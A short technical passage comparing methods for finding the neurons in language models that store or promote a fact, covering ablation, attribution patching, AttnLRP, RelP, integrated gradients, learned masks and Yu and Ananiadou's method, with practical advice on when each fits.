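Ablation is the right method for measuring the effect of removing one neuron, and in a model the size of BERT it is practical to ablate every neuron. In larger models, attribution patching can narrow hundreds of thousands of neurons to a number small enough to ablate. AttnLRP is a promising alternative for this first step because it credits neurons for changing which tokens the model attends to. RelP has the best results on individual neurons so far, but those results come from grammar tasks, and anyone who uses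 it on facts should check that it doesn't miss neurons that direct attention to the fact's subject.

Whole-layer integrated gradients works well for a single fact with a handful of prompts, especially when the model is confident and many neurons contribute to the answer. It needs no training and no second prompt, and it gives credit to neurons even when removing any one of them would change little. A learned mask is worth training when there are hundreds of prompts and the goal is to find a set of neurons that works together. The mask should be trained to match the model's normal output, because training it to maximize the right answer's logit selects neurons for raising that logit instead.

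Yu and Ananiadou's method is the best choice for finding neurons that promote an answer directly, and it can also find the query neurons that activate them. It can also be used to check a list from integrated gradients with little compute. If a neuron has a high attribution score but does not directly promote "Dublin", it must act through later layers or by suppressing other words.
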